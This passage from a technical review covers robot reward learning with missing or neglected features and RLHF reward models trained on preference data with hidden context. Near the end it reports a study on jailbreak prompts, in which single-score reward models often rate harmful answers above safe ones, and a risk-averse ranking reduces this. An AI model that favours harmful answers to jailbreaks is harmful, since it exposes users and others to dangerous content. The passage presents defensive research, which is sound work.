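This has the same form as the noisily rational model, so it allows for some wobble in the person's movements. The training loss for each ordered pair is −log P. If the network gives the earlier position 0.9 and the later one 0.4, P is about 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. If it swaps the two values, P is 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.97. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss.

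Order alone doesn't put different traces on the same scale. One trace might run from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.1, although both begin right above the laptop. The robot therefore also pairs the starting points of different traces, and does the same with the end points. For these pairs, the loss is smallest when the two values are equal, which makes P 50 per cent. If a trace can't start at the feature's highest value or end at its lowest, the person can rate those points from 0 to 10.

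The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, so the feature doesn't yet affect its behaviour. To set the weight, it goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It compares the feature's total along the planned path with its total along the path altered by the push, and changes the weight in proportion to the difference. Suppose the total closeness to the laptop was 5 on the planned path and 3 after the push, and the robot multiplies the difference by 0.1. The weight moves from 0 to 0.1 × (3 − 5) = −0.2, so the robot treats closeness as a penalty. It then plans a new path and carries on.

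The robot therefore uses the traces to learn what to measure and the push to learn whether the person wants more or less of it. A robot that responded to unexplained pushes only by learning less from them would have discarded most of the information in that push.

### How well the traces worked

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on a real arm with an expert as the teacher. The six features were:

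- height above the table
- keeping the cup upright
- horizontal distance from a laptop
- the same distance with the laptop in a position that was not in the training data
- distance from a person, with more space needed in front of them than beside them
- avoiding two objects and, to a lesser extent, the gap between them.

The expert recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the more complex ones. The researchers trained networks on different subsets of the traces and compared the networks' outputs with the true feature values at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The trained networks were much more accurate than untrained ones, and accuracy generally improved with more traces. The gap between two objects was the hardest feature to learn. With ten traces, the network learned its general shape but not the details.

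The robot also needed help choosing its inputs. When a network received both positions and rotations, it sometimes picked up accidental patterns, so the main tests gave it only whichever was relevant. An automatic procedure chose the right input in about 85 per cent of experiments. In a home, a robot would have to rely on such a procedure or ask the person another question.

The researchers then tested whether the new features led to better reward functions. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features, one of which was irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. A comparison method received the same two features and tried to learn the rest from demonstrations of the whole task. FERL's reward functions were closer to the true ones regardless of how many traces or demonstrations the methods received, even though the comparison method had more recorded positions to learn from.

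In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three of these features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out sessions with the real robot. They practised on another feature first, then gave ten traces for each of the three. The features they taught had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. The robot used these features to learn a more accurate reward function than the comparison method did, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real arm. The better teachers were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results, so a person's confidence may help identify badly taught features.

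The study assumed, without testing, that the robot could detect the missing feature. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, and experts supplied the pushes that set that feature's weight. The study therefore provides good evidence that a robot can use feature traces, but it does not show that people would recognise what had bothered them and then teach it. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected the robot probably knows what they were trying to change, but note that the person might still be unable to teach a feature as abstract as comfort.

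A false alarm would also waste time, because the robot would stop working and ask for perhaps ten movements to teach it something it already knew.

### When every feature comes from the person

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to a robot that starts with no features. The person teaches each feature with traces, then gives a few demonstrations to show how the features combine. In tests with expert teachers, the true reward depended on one, two or three features. For the three-feature task, FERL used up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, while the comparison method used up to 30 demonstrations. FERL learned more accurate reward functions in most cases, although the comparison method produced equally good paths when only the height above the table mattered.

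FERL had no reliable advantage when it used features taught by the 12 participants in the user study. One inaccurate feature had still been useful when engineers had programmed the others, but the errors were too large when people had taught every feature. The researchers attribute this partly to the mouse interface. The comparison method also had expert data from the real arm again. Even so, the result suggests that new features should supplement a designed list rather than replace it.

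Bobu and colleagues set the threshold for β at 0.1 and did not tune it extensively. They also ask how the robot can know, after a successful question, that it has learned the right thing. They suggest recalculating β with the new feature included, or showing the person what the feature measures and letting them reject it, but leave both ideas to future work.

### Language models that propose the missing feature

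Most people would guess that someone who moves a cup away from a laptop is worried about spills. A language model can make the same guess, and the person doesn't have to teach it what a laptop is. ALGAE, the method of Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, uses such guesses to build a list of features one at a time:

1. The robot starts with one feature, its distance from the goal. It fits the weight to the person's demonstrations and works out the best path under the resulting reward function.
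2. It compares this path with one of the demonstrations. If the two are similar enough, it stops.
3. If they differ, it gives GPT-4o both paths, a description of the task and scene, and the list of known features. The model has to name one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better.
4. The model writes code to measure that feature. The robot adds the feature to its list, fits all the weights again and returns to the comparison.

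Contrasting the two paths keeps the list of features short. A model given only a description of the scene may suggest a feature for every object in it, and a robot with many irrelevant features can learn false patterns from a few demonstrations. In ALGAE, each new feature must explain an error the robot still makes.

Peng and colleagues compared ALGAE with three other methods. Two received all their features from the language model at the start, and in one of these the language model also chose the weights. The third learned directly from the raw positions of the arm and objects. The table shows scores for a simulated arm carrying coffee to a new goal, with 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst.

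| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model proposes features and weights at the start | Model proposes only features at the start | Raw positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop distance | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Random paths scored between 0.36 and 0.39. ALGAE clearly led on distance to the laptop, but on distance to the person it did no better than a model that guessed everything at the start. The results were similar when the relevant object moved instead of the goal. Each score comes from three runs, and some standard errors exceed 0.1, so the smaller differences are uncertain. On simple grid mazes, ALGAE scored 0.99 or higher. It also improved over several rounds when two features were missing. On a legged robot that fetched a watering can,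 watered a plant and threw away a wet rag, it outperformed the one method tested against it.

Peng and colleagues state in their abstract that ALGAE can recognise when features are missing. But in the experiments, the robot decided whether to continue by comparing the two paths on their true features, including the ones it was supposed to lack, so its detection of missing features was effectively perfect. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that, ideally, a person would judge whether the robot's behaviour was right. The results therefore show that a language model can often name a missing feature once something else has established that there is one.

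### Proposals based on what the person says

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses both the person's words and a language model's knowledge of common concerns. After the person types a correction, the language model first checks for a missing feature by judging whether the known features cover the correction, and suggests a new feature only if they don't. It then looks for a broader purpose behind the correction, so that "laptop" may become "electronics", and removes features that seem irrelevant. FLEX uses demonstrations to set the features' weights.

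In seven navigation problems that needed different combinations of these edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same kind of scale. ALGAE matched FLEX when the robot only had to add a feature, but when the robot also had to broaden one and remove another, ALGAE scored 0.69 and FLEX scored 0.99. The scores measure the robot's behaviour, so they test the judgement about gaps only indirectly.

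The difference grew as corrections accumulated. In simulated tasks with five corrections in a row, FLEX learned the right reward function after one or two corrections and continued to perform well, while ALGAE collected irrelevant features and got worse. Twelve people then saw the robot's path next to the path it should have taken and typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences.

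FLEX uses only part of the information in a correction. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it uses the sentence to choose features but ignores what "even further" implies about the weight. The broadening step can also overgeneralize. A person who worries about an expensive laptop may not mind coffee near an old calculator, and a robot that avoids both might take a needlessly long route.

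Other recent systems use language models to narrow down what the robot already measures. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model mark the relevant parts of the robot's scene description and clarify ambiguous instructions. Merker and colleagues have the robot tell people which known feature it is unsure about. Both approaches require the robot to have the right feature from the start.

### The person's knowledge and the model's guess

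A person who pushes a cup away knows best why they did it, but they have to express the reason in a form the robot can use. To give a trace, they must move the arm so that the feature steadily weakens, which is easy for distance but awkward for a rule such as "never cross this line". If they can use words instead, they only have to name the concern, and within seconds a language model can write code to measure it. The model can even suggest the concern unprompted if it is a common one.

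The papers on ALGAE and FLEX both report that their methods depend on the model's assumptions matching what the person wants, and the FLEX paper says that its method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, someone might move the cup away from a faded placemat because the placemat belonged to their grandmother. A model that sees a laptop nearby will probably suggest the laptop as the reason. If the placemat lies beside the laptop, a feature based on the laptop will also fit the demonstration.

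Errors from the two sources also look different. A badly taught feature tends to be noisy, and the person may notice the robot behaving erratically. When a language model guesses wrong, its code can measure the wrong thing precisely, so the robot behaves sensibly until the objects move.

A robot could combine the two sources. A language model could suggest several possible reasons for a push, and the robot could ask the person which, if any, was right. People in Cakmak and Thomaz's study also preferred to ask about specific guesses. Such a question would be quicker to answer than a request for ten traces, which the robot could save for cases where every suggestion was wrong. None of these experiments tested such a system.

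These experiments also provide little evidence about how well people can identify their own reasons. In the user studies of FERL, Pragmatic Feature Preferences and FLEX, the researchers supplied the preference, so participants only had to communicate something they had just read or seen. Someone at home might push the cup away without having put the reason into words. If the robot then asks "Is it because of the laptop?", they may agree because it sounds plausible.

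## Robot experiments on features that were known but poorly taught

An underspecified feature is already on the robot's list of features, so the person doesn't have to name or teach a new one. The robot only has to find out whether the person considered a feature that varied widely across the demonstrations, such as distance from the laptop, unimportant or just neglected it.

Most methods assume that a poorly taught feature is unimportant. For example, *Shades of Success* (2026), which describes a way to judge how well robots handle objects, assumes that demonstrations "consistently preserve the aspects of the task that matter".

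### Why more of the same demonstrations won't help

With the separate β that Merker and colleagues give each feature, the noisily rational model becomes:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is the value of a feature along the path, w is its weight and β is the care the person took over it. Take two paths that differ only in the laptop feature, which is 1 on the path that stays clear and 0 on the path that passes close by. The probability that the person demonstrates the clear path depends only on β × w for the laptop:

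| Care taken (β) | Weight (w) | Product | Probability of the clear path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Someone who badly wants to keep the laptop safe but pays no attention to it demonstrates the same paths as an attentive person who doesn't care about it. More demonstrations given with the same level of attention only improve the estimate of how much the person cares multiplied by how much attention they pay.

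Milli and colleagues identified a harmless kind of error in β, which rescales every weight equally. But when each feature has its own β, each weight can be wrong by a different factor, so the robot may rank a path beside the laptop above one that avoids it.

The robot can tell neglect from indifference by changing β, which it can do by drawing the person's attention to the laptop. If the next few paths all keep well clear of the laptop, the earlier paths were scattered because the person was neglecting it. If the paths scatter as before, the person probably doesn't mind how close they come to it.

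### Finding the neglected features

Merker and colleagues' method, *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*, first measures how much each feature varied across the demonstrations. If three paths have laptop-distance values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is (0.3² + 0² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.09. If their uprightness values are 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, the variance is 0.0001.

Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs *reference distributions* to interpret these numbers. These distributions show how much each feature varies when a person attends to it and when they don't. Merker and colleagues built them from simulated people. For every possible subset of the features, they simulated someone who attended only to that subset, and generated 20 demonstrations. They then drew ten demonstrations at random, recorded each feature's variance, and repeated this 500 times.

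The robot can now apply Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the observed variance in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.6 if the person neglected the laptop and 0.05 if they attended to it. If the robot started with even odds, the probability of neglect is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 92 per cent.

If it started with a 20 per cent probability of neglect, the result is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 75 per cent, so the starting belief matters a good deal even when the evidence favours neglect by twelve to one.

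The robot doesn't judge the features one at a time. It compares whole sets of possibly neglected features, multiplying the likelihoods within each set, and picks the most probable set. Suppose the variance in uprightness has a likelihood of 0.02 under neglect and 0.7 under attention, and that all sets are equally probable at the start:

| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
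| None | 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 | 7.5% |
| Laptop distance | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 89.7% |
| Uprightness | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 | 2.6% |

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the variances are independent given what the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If the laptop is next to the person's elbow, steering carefully around the laptop will also keep a steady distance from the elbow, and the robot may infer that the person taught both features well.

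According to the paper, a feature can also be underspecified because it stays constant during teaching or is hard to exercise, as when an obstacle sits at the far edge of the workspace. Such a feature hardly varies, so a test that looks for wide variation is likely to miss it.

### Filtering out irrelevant features

Features that nobody cares about vary widely too. In the simulated coffee scene, the distance to a fork changes from path to path, and a robot that asked about the fork would waste the person's time. Each added feature also doubles the number of sets to compare, so four features give 16 sets and eight give 256.

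Merker and colleagues therefore first have a language model, GPT-5.2, remove irrelevant features. The model receives a description of the task and the full list of features, and labels each one as relevant or irrelevant. It is instructed to call a feature relevant only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. This keeps the number of pointless questions low, but someone with an unusual wish, such as keeping the cup away from one particular bowl, would never be asked about it. The task description also made the model's job easier by mentioning that the cup was fragile and might slip, and that a person was right next to the table.

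*Masked IRL* gives some idea of how reliable such filters are. It had GPT-4o decide which of the 19 numbers describing a similar scene mattered for an instruction. Given clear instructions, GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers, and 79 per cent of those it picked were relevant. Given ambiguous ones, such as "Stay away", it found 91 per cent of the relevant numbers, and only 53 per cent of its picks were relevant. A learner that deleted every number GPT-4o rejected performed poorly, probably because it couldn't recover those rejected by mistake. A learner that was only discouraged from using the rejected numbers did much better. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying deletes rejected features outright, so it can't recover a relevant feature that its filter rejects by mistake.

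### Asking for another demonstration

Once the robot has chosen a set, it tells the person, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature.

It then learns one set of weights from all the demonstrations. For the original ones, it assigns a low β to the neglected features and a high β to the others, and for the new ones it does the reverse. As a result, the scatter around the laptop in the original demonstrations no longer counts as strong evidence that the laptop is unimportant. If the person lets the cup tilt a little while concentrating on the laptop in the new demonstrations, this has little effect on what the robot had already learned about keeping the cup upright.

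Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four relevant features, followed by up to five new ones. The robot learned faster than robots that asked about random features, and came close to one that knew the neglected features from the start. The advantage varied in size but held for every neglected feature and every pair. It also held when the scene contained four irrelevant objects that the language model had to filter out. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

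### The first user study

An experiment with twelve real people tested whether a robot gets better demonstrations when it names the feature it is uncertain about. Participants guided a physical arm by hand under three conditions. In the *unguided* condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the *rollout* condition, it first carried out the path it currently thought best, so that people could see what was wrong. In the *explanation* condition, it named the uncertain feature. Under each condition, each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The initial teaching had neglected distance to the laptop in one task and distance to people in the other.

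The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward function improved, as a fraction of the range of possible scores. It improved by 0.021 after an explanation, but got worse by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after a rollout. Explanation differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.001), though an improvement of 0.021 is small in absolute terms.

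However, this comparison combines the effect of explanations on the demonstrations with the effect of re-weighting them. The robot re-weighted demonstrations only in the explanation condition, because only that condition gave it grounds for assuming what the person had attended to. When Merker and colleagues removed the re-weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as demonstrations in the other conditions. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although explanations still did slightly better. Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The explanation justified that interpretation, but there is little evidence that it made the demonstrations themselves more informative.

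After an explanation, nearly all participants reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem. Their demonstrations also differed more from one another on the features the robot had not named. In the task about distance to people, the spread between participants in distance to the laptop was more than three times as large as in the unguided condition.

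The named feature also showed more spread, but this was because people interpreted the robot's message differently. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. The robot had named the feature without saying what it needed to know about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a visualisation of the intended behaviour.

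Explanations didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported. Five of the 12 people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred rollouts said it was easier to repair a path they could see.

### Choosing between paths instead

Asking for new demonstrations relies on someone who has already struggled to give them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues have the robot produce the paths instead, so the person only has to choose between two of them.

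The usual way to combine demonstrations with preference queries is to learn a belief from the demonstrations and choose questions by information gain under that belief. If the person neglected the laptop, this belief may already be misleading about the laptop's weight, and the first few answers go towards undoing the mistake. The new method edits the belief before asking anything. The result, which the paper calls an *informed prior*, treats three kinds of feature differently:

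| Feature | What the robot keeps from the demonstrations | Starting belief about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate and its uncertainty | As learned |
| Neglected | Nothing | Any value is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Nothing | Close to zero |

To identify irrelevant features, the robot asks the language model ten times whether a feature is relevant. The more of these answers are "irrelevant", the more tightly the robot's belief about the feature's weight concentrates around zero. Later answers can still move the weight away from zero, so this filter is more forgiving than the earlier one.

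Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the standard information-gain rule picks pairs of paths that differ on them. With each question, the robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it. If it does, it assumes the person chose based on that feature alone.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the coffee task and on a scene in which the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gap, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated teaching had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant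 features scored between the two methods, so much of the gain came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features.

That step backfires when the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, because it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again from the answers. In the coffee scene, the robot sometimes made this mistake with height above the table, and it initially did worse than a robot that knew which features were neglected.

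### When attention stays on one feature too long

In the simulations with one neglected feature, attaching an explanation to every question helped at first, but the learned reward function started getting worse after a few questions. This happened because the squares of the robot's weights must add up to no more than 1, so when one weight grows large, the others have to shrink.

Suppose four features matter equally, so that each true weight is 0.5 and the squares add up to 1. The robot asks only about the laptop, and the person consistently prefers the path further from it. Each answer fits a larger laptop weight slightly better, but none provides information about how the laptop compares with the other features. If the estimated laptop weight rises to 0.8, the squares of the other three weights can add up to only 0.36, which leaves about 0.35 for each weight. The robot now treats staying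 away from the laptop as more than twice as important as keeping the cup upright.

When two features were neglected, the explanations neither helped nor hurt much. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, but leave the timing to future work. One participant in their user study was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

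### The second user study

Twelve people answered ten questions in each of two versions of the coffee task, under all four combinations of prior (standard or informed) and explanations (with or without). The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward function (both p < 0.001), by about the same amount, and using both worked better than using either alone.

Explanations helped under the standard prior, which is surprising because in simulation they made the standard method perform worse in the long run. A possible reason is that the simulated people weighed every feature in each comparison when the robot gave no explanation. Real people may find that hard, and so benefit more from knowing which features to consider. Participants found questions with an explanation easier to answer and better understood why the robot asked them. They also reported a lower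 workload, about 17 on a 100-point scale compared with 25 without one. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn.

The researchers compared the effort of choosing with that of demonstrating, using these ratings and those from the explanation condition of the first study. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for preference queries and 31.7 for demonstrations. A gap was likely because clicking a button is less tiring than moving a robot arm, and the two groups were different people. Overall workload was 17.4 for queries and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant.

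Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned paths on a physical robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the initial teaching had neglected distance to a cat, the standard method, even after ten questions, still brought the knife noticeably closer to the cat than the informed prior did.

### What the researchers told the robot

In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected. The studies therefore tested asking people and using their answers, and only the simulations tested whether the robot could notice on its own which feature was neglected. In the second study, a simulated person supplied the initial demonstrations, so participants' own lapses of attention played no part.

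The simulations tested whether the robot could notice neglected features under favorable conditions. The simulated people either attended closely to a feature or ignored it completely, and the robot's reference distributions came from simulated people of the same kind. A real person's attention may drift within a single path or settle somewhere between these extremes. Nobody has yet shown that the variance test can identify what a particular real person neglected.

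These experiments also didn't include anyone who was indifferent to a feature that most people would care about. The researchers told participants in both studies that all four features mattered, and the simulated people cared about all four. The original question was whether the person neglected the laptop or doesn't mind, and in these experiments the answer was always neglect. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. That would probably save time, because people answered Cakmak and Thomaz's feature queries within seconds, while each demonstration in the first study took about 17 seconds and the robot asked for three.

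If the feature that matters isn't on the robot's list, both methods can mistake the missing feature for one that was poorly taught. For example, someone might keep a full cup well away from the laptop but let an empty one pass close by. Because the distances vary widely, a robot with no feature for fullness may conclude that the person neglected the laptop. It will then ask them to concentrate on the laptop, even though they taught that carefully.

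Ngui and colleagues tested a preference that a robot arm avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. Their system lets a person teach indifference directly, by moving a closed cup around the laptop and marking the movement as "no preference". Two of their models learned almost perfectly that the arm didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed. FERL has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same avoidance in both cases. The new models still needed someone to list "open" among the properties an object can have.

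### Showing people what would have worked

The rollouts in the first study often left people unsure what the robot had misunderstood. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) had already tried a different remedy for this problem in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*. Their robots learn a policy directly from images and can fail when the scene changes. For example, a robot trained with metal and ceramic mugs may crash when its owner asks for a glass one. In MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Peng says that usually "when they fail, we don't really know why".

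The method works as follows:

1. The person watches the failed attempt and demonstrates the task once.
2. The system edits the image of the scene, changing the colour or shape of an object or removing it, until the robot's actions match the demonstration. It looks for the smallest change that achieves this.
3. The person sees the robot succeed in the edited scene, for instance with a ceramic mug in place of the glass one. The system asks whether that difference should matter for the task.
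4. If the person says no, the system makes copies of the demonstration with many different values of that property and retrains the robot on them.

The edited scene is a *counterfactual*, a case that differs from the real one in a known way. Like an explanation, it points to a specific property, but it also shows the person how that property affects the robot.

In a pilot study, five people tried to pick out the relevant properties without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. Two selected too many because they didn't know what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few because they had trouble imagining scenes other than the one in front of them. In the main study, 20 people worked through 12 failures each. They identified the property that had caused the failure significantly more often with counterfactuals than with the failed behaviour alone. The benefit was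 largest in a tabletop task with 29 possible shapes and 81 colours.

Unlike the studies by Merker and colleagues, this one varied whether the property mattered. The researchers again assigned the goals, giving some participants a goal such as reaching any object and others a goal such as reaching the blue one. A program supplied the demonstrations. When colour or another changed property mattered, participants correctly said so 79 per cent of the time. In the other 21 per cent of cases, their answer would have taught the robot to ignore it.

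Peng and colleagues assume that the system has a list of properties and can edit each of them in an image. They search every possible edit, which would be impractical in a cluttered kitchen. In some test tasks, the researchers had moved an object, but location was not on the list. No edit could reproduce the demonstration, and the right answer for the participant was that none of the listed properties had caused the failure. A robot could treat a failed search like this as a sign that its list is incomplete and ask what else had changed, but Peng and colleagues' system retrains on the single demonstration.

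## Analyses of preference data with hidden context and uncertain reward models

The robots in these experiments could ask questions of the person teaching them. But developers of language models usually collect and pool judgements from many people, then train on them later, when those people are no longer available to answer questions.

In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices. The noisily rational model with β set to 1, which language-model researchers call the Bradley–Terry model, converts the scores into choice probabilities. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores.

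A reward model has no fixed list of features, so it can learn to respond to anything it can infer from the text, but it cannot use information outside the text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context* if it affected the judgement. Examples include who the judge was, what instructions they followed and even the day of the week.

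### A split that looks like indifference

Suppose half the judges always prefer answer A because they like detail, and half always prefer answer B because they like brevity. The reward model fits the pooled data best by giving both answers the same score, which predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice. It would learn the same scores if every judge were indifferent and picked at random. Either answer would suit indifferent users, but would disappoint half of the divided group. A system could please everyone in that group by first asking each user whether they want a short or a detailed answer.

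Asking one person the same question five times separates the two cases. An indifferent person gives five identical answers with probability 2/32, or about 6 per cent. For someone with a lasting preference, the probability is close to 1, and it is still about 77 per cent if they slip one time in twenty. Like the repeated elbow pair, this test fails if the person answers out of habit. It also works only for context that stays fixed between the questions, so asking five times on a Monday can't reveal an effect of the weekday.

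Asking more people doesn't help distinguish an indifferent group from a divided one. Four people judging the pair split two against two with probability 6/16, whether they are all indifferent or are drawn at random from the divided group.

Real judges disagree often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and their preferences diverged on about 39 per cent of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, with three to five judges per pair, the figure was 24 per cent. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, sometimes several for one pair:

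| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one answer the assistant described itself as a robust database, and in the other it displayed a database's command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. The causes given for people's choices are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately.

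Standard reward models hardly distinguish pairs of answers that judges disagree about from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. It separated the two answers by 1.57 points on average when the judges agreed on a preference and by 1.22 when they disagreed. When some judges strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34. A language model trained with this reward model would learn to favor one side's preferred answer almost as strongly as an answer that everyone prefers.

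### How a single score combines conflicting judgements

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single-score model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives. If an answer has two rivals, and beats one in 90 per cent of comparisons and the other in 30 per cent, its Borda count is 60 per cent. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

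This rule ignores how much each judge cares. The paper describes a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are in this group, and that the answers have these values:

| Answer | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
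|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Covers something else | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average value, but the reward model learns to score it lower. The comparisons can't correct this mistake. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income users, its average value would fall to 0.4 and the other answer would be better on average, but every judge would make the same choices. The paper proves that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has.

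If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when context matters much more for some answers than for others, as with the grant.

### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning* gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and

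P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

When the divided group compares only answers A and B, this formula is no improvement, because equal means predict 50 per cent whatever the standard deviations are. Comparisons with other answers provide the evidence of a split. Suppose half the judges would give A a score of 10 and half would give it 0, while everyone would give a poor answer 1 and an excellent one 9. A then wins half its comparisons with each. A single score of 5 for A would predict that it beats the poor answer 98 per cent of the time and the excellent one 2 per cent of the time. A mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 20 predicts 58 and 42 per cent, much closer to the actual 50.

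The same pattern would appear if judges could not understand A and chose at random whenever they saw it. A wide spread can therefore mean that judges disagree or that they are confused, just as a low β can mean a missing feature or a careless person. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count both disagreement and confusion as hidden context.

To measure the effect over a whole dataset, they calculate

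r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average of σ²).

If the mean scores of different answers have a variance of 4 and the average σ² is 1, r² is 0.8. Under the model, hidden context accounts for the remaining 20 per cent of the variation.

### Helpful and harmless answers in one dataset

The researchers tested this measure on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had picked the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one model on all the comparisons without labeling which instruction the judges had followed, so the instruction became hidden context.

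| Training data | Variation attributed to hidden context, mean-and-deviation version | Same, fixed-scores version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11% | 37% |
| Harmlessness only | 23% | 47% |
| Both | 47% | 59% |

Both versions detected an effect from mixing the data. But the percentages depend heavily on the version and are well above zero even when every judge had the same instruction, so they work better for comparing datasets than as absolute measurements. Individual taste and error also contribute to the variation, so the last row does not show that the conflict between the two instructions causes half of it.

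The conflict matters in practice for *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A harmful answer to such a prompt often looks more helpful than a refusal. The researchers gave reward models pairs of harmful and safe answers and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also checked how often each model agreed with human judges about helpfulness on harmless prompts.

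| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed-scores version, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed-scores version, both, ranked by a very low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the model ranks each answer by the first percentile of its predicted scores, the level that the score should exceed 99 per cent of the time. Suppose a safe answer has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the first percentile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is about −0.2 for the safe answer and −2.7 for the harmful one. The safe answer therefore ranks higher despite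 its lower mean.

Predicting a distribution without this caution made the model slightly more vulnerable. With it, the model avoids some damage, like the robots that learned less from unexplained pushes, but does so without identifying that the judges had two sets of instructions. The experiment tests whether a model can detect hidden context, but not whether it can ask about it.

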